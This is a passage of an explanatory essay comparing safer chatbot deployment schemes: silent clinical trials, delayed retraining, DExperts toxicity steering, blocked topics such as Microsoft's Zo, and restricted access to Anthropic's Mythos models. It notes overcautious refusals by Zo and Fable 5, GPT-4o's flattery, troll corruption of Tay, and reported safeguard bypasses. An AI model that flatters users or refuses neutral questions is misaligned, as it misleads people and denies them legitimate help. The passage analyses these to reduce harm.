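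Fewer recorded errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI Consult in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect.

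Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-alert responses and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%. So a model can do well in a silent trial and still have little effect when people see its answers.

A forum owner could run a chatbot silently by having it draft answers to newcomers' questions while members answer them as usual. An electrician could check the drafts about wiring. But to learn whether newcomers would understand and trust the drafts, the owner would have to show them to some. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a limited rollout after the silent stage, with close monitoring and rules fixed in advance for when to stop.

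### Collecting now and releasing later

A chatbot with live updating can learn from a message within minutes and use what it learned in the next conversation. With delayed updating, the developer collects messages for a set period, filters them, trains a new version, and tests it against the old one. The public then gets a fixed model until the next release.

The delay mainly protects against corruption. Trolls who flood the forum in the morning can't change the chatbot by the afternoon, and staff have time to notice something odd. The developer can also keep the old version if the new one does worse in tests, which might have saved the simulated shopping model that learned from customers' polite thanks.

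Kwong and colleagues followed the same pattern with their kidney model, which they retrained and retested before any clinician used it.

The drawback is that the model is always out of date. Suppose a forum releases a new abuse detector every three months and needs one month to filter the data and test the model. The newest comments in the detector's training data are one month old on the day of release and four months old when the next version replaces it. On average, a new insult can spread for two and a half months before the detector learns it. In the meantime, the owner could add urgent ones to a list of banned phrases.

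Delay does little against faults that don't come from learning. It would not have stopped users from dictating tweets to Tay, or Grok from taking in other people's posts while it composed its replies. Delay also depends on tests that catch the faults, and OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery.

A model can also change in use without its owner training it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that suppliers release new versions, organisations edit their prompts, and the documents a system draws on change. Anyone who wants a fixed model has to hold all of these constant. The same paper describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let medical models change during a trial, under continuous monitoring, because the results of a single test on a frozen model soon stop being accurate for the system in use.

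### Steering with a toxic model

Toxic comments can help a chatbot even if it never trains on them. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses three models at once: a base model that generates the text, an "anti-expert" trained on toxic comments, and an "expert" trained on harmless comments from the same source. The expert and anti-expert never select words themselves, so the public reads nothing written by either.

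For each possible next word, every model gives a score, which would normally go straight into a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If z is the base model's score, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's, DExperts uses

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where α sets the strength of the steering. Subtracting one from the other cancels what the expert and the anti-expert have in common, such as the style of online comments, and leaves mostly the difference between toxic and harmless text.

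In this invented example, α = 2, the strength that Liu and colleagues used to reduce toxicity. The chatbot has written "Your question is" and has three candidates for the next word.

| Word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 41% | 82% |
| common | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 18% | 14% |
| stupid | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 41% | 4% |

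The method considers only words that the base model already found reasonably likely, so the other two models can't introduce a word from nowhere.

Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless sentence openings and 25 continuations of each. They counted the openings that had at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more from Perspective. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

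| System | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Harmless-comment model alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 with the anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 with both | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Training on harmless comments hardly helped by itself. Most of the benefit came from the model trained on toxic comments, which supports the idea that a company's archive of deleted comments is worth keeping. Even a small archive can be useful, since DExperts did roughly as well with about 650 toxic comments as the best earlier method in the study.

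Perspective may make the method look better than it is, since Jigsaw supplied both Perspective and the comments used for training. People who compared single continuations did find DExperts less toxic than GPT-2, but only by 10 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the larger drop, because most of the continuations they saw were probably harmless whichever system wrote them.

The approach has two drawbacks. The developer has to run three models for every word, although small steering models worked as well as large ones. The developer also has to keep a model that is good at writing abuse. Anyone who steals it could use it to write abuse or to steer another model toward abuse, because this kind of steering works in both directions. Liu and colleagues used one pair of models, trained on film reviews, to make text either more positive or more negative.

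Newer methods often steer a single network's internal numbers, as in the experiments with 4chan data, so they need no extra models. A hidden model can also act as a gatekeeper instead of adjusting each word. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses classifiers to look for risky requests. Questions in areas such as cybersecurity and biology go to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A gatekeeper's decisions are easier to log and check than thousands of small changes to word scores, but its mistakes block whole answers.

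### Blocked topics

In December 2016, Microsoft launched Zo, a successor to Tay with restrictions on the topics it would discuss. Zo ran until 2019, compared with 16 hours for Tay, so Microsoft evidently found it more acceptable.

Zo still gave offence. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". The same month, it called Microsoft's own Windows 10 spyware when asked about it.

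A year later, the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin found that Zo would discuss Christianity but refused to continue when someone mentioned the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even in a neutral or friendly way. Microsoft may have tightened the rules after the remark about the Quran, so the same rules may not have caused both failures. Still, the two episodes show that the method is blunt. A rule triggered by a word treats a question about a holiday the same way as an insult, and the people it turns away are often those whose religion or region is on the list.

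Suppose a forum's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a month, and 1,000 of them mention religion. It would answer 20 of those 1,000 offensively, along with 30 of the other 99,000. Blocking religion as a topic prevents 20 of the 50 offensive answers, but it also refuses 980 messages that the chatbot would have answered inoffensively. The owner may accept that for a chatbot about home repairs, where hardly anyone needs to discuss religion, but it isn't worthwhile for a general chatbot.

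A classifier that judges the whole message should do better than a list of words, but it also needs a cutoff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

### Access for selected users

A developer can also leave the model's answers unchanged and restrict who can read them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic feared the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses in their software first.

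By Anthropic's own count, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws had become the bottleneck. It was adding about 150 organisations, but it expected that hundreds of thousands would eventually need such tools. Everyone else had to wait, which is the main drawback of selected access.

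Limiting access to selected users also works only if they keep the model to themselves. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's practices. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking.

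Each new partner adds another possible source of leaks. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200.

In the June announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had safeguards good enough to release such hacking skills to the public. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, but with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity work instead of trying to separate defenders from attackers. Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

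Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor, already known flaws. It also said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal way to defeat the safeguards, though it expected someone eventually would. That statement doesn't include the government's own reasoning, so it is hard to judge who was right. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* lists a newer version, Fable 5.1, as generally available from 1 September, with Mythos 5.1 still reserved for vetted organisations.

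For a forum's chatbot, selected access could mean opening it to 200 volunteers who know they are testing something. Any offensive answer would reach few people, and the owner could remove a troll from the group. But volunteers tend to be keen and experienced, and security engineers are even less typical of the public. Good behaviour with either group is weak evidence of how a model would treat a confused newcomer.

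### The six arrangements compared

The table compares each arrangement with a chatbot that is open to everyone and learns live from its users. Most of them don't reduce the last risk, because that risk depends on which tools and powers the staff give a model.

| Arrangement | Offensive or false speech | Corrupted judgement | Disclosure of training text | Influence on people | Influence on other models | Actions from inside the company |
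|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved replies | Much lower | Can only cause a bad choice from the list | Much lower if staff check the list for private text | Lower, but still suggests what to write | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Silent trial | None during the trial | Harmless during the trial and easier to find | None during the trial | None during the trial | Unchanged if developers train on the stored answers | None if software only stores the answers |
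| Delayed release | Lower if the tests look for it | Lower | Lower if filters remove private text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Steering by a hidden model | Lower | Trolls have another model to corrupt | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Higher, by design | Unchanged |
| Blocked topics | Lower on those topics | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Lower on those topics | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Selected users | Reaches fewer people | Fewer trolls | Fewer people can extract it | Reaches fewer people | Unchanged | Unchanged |
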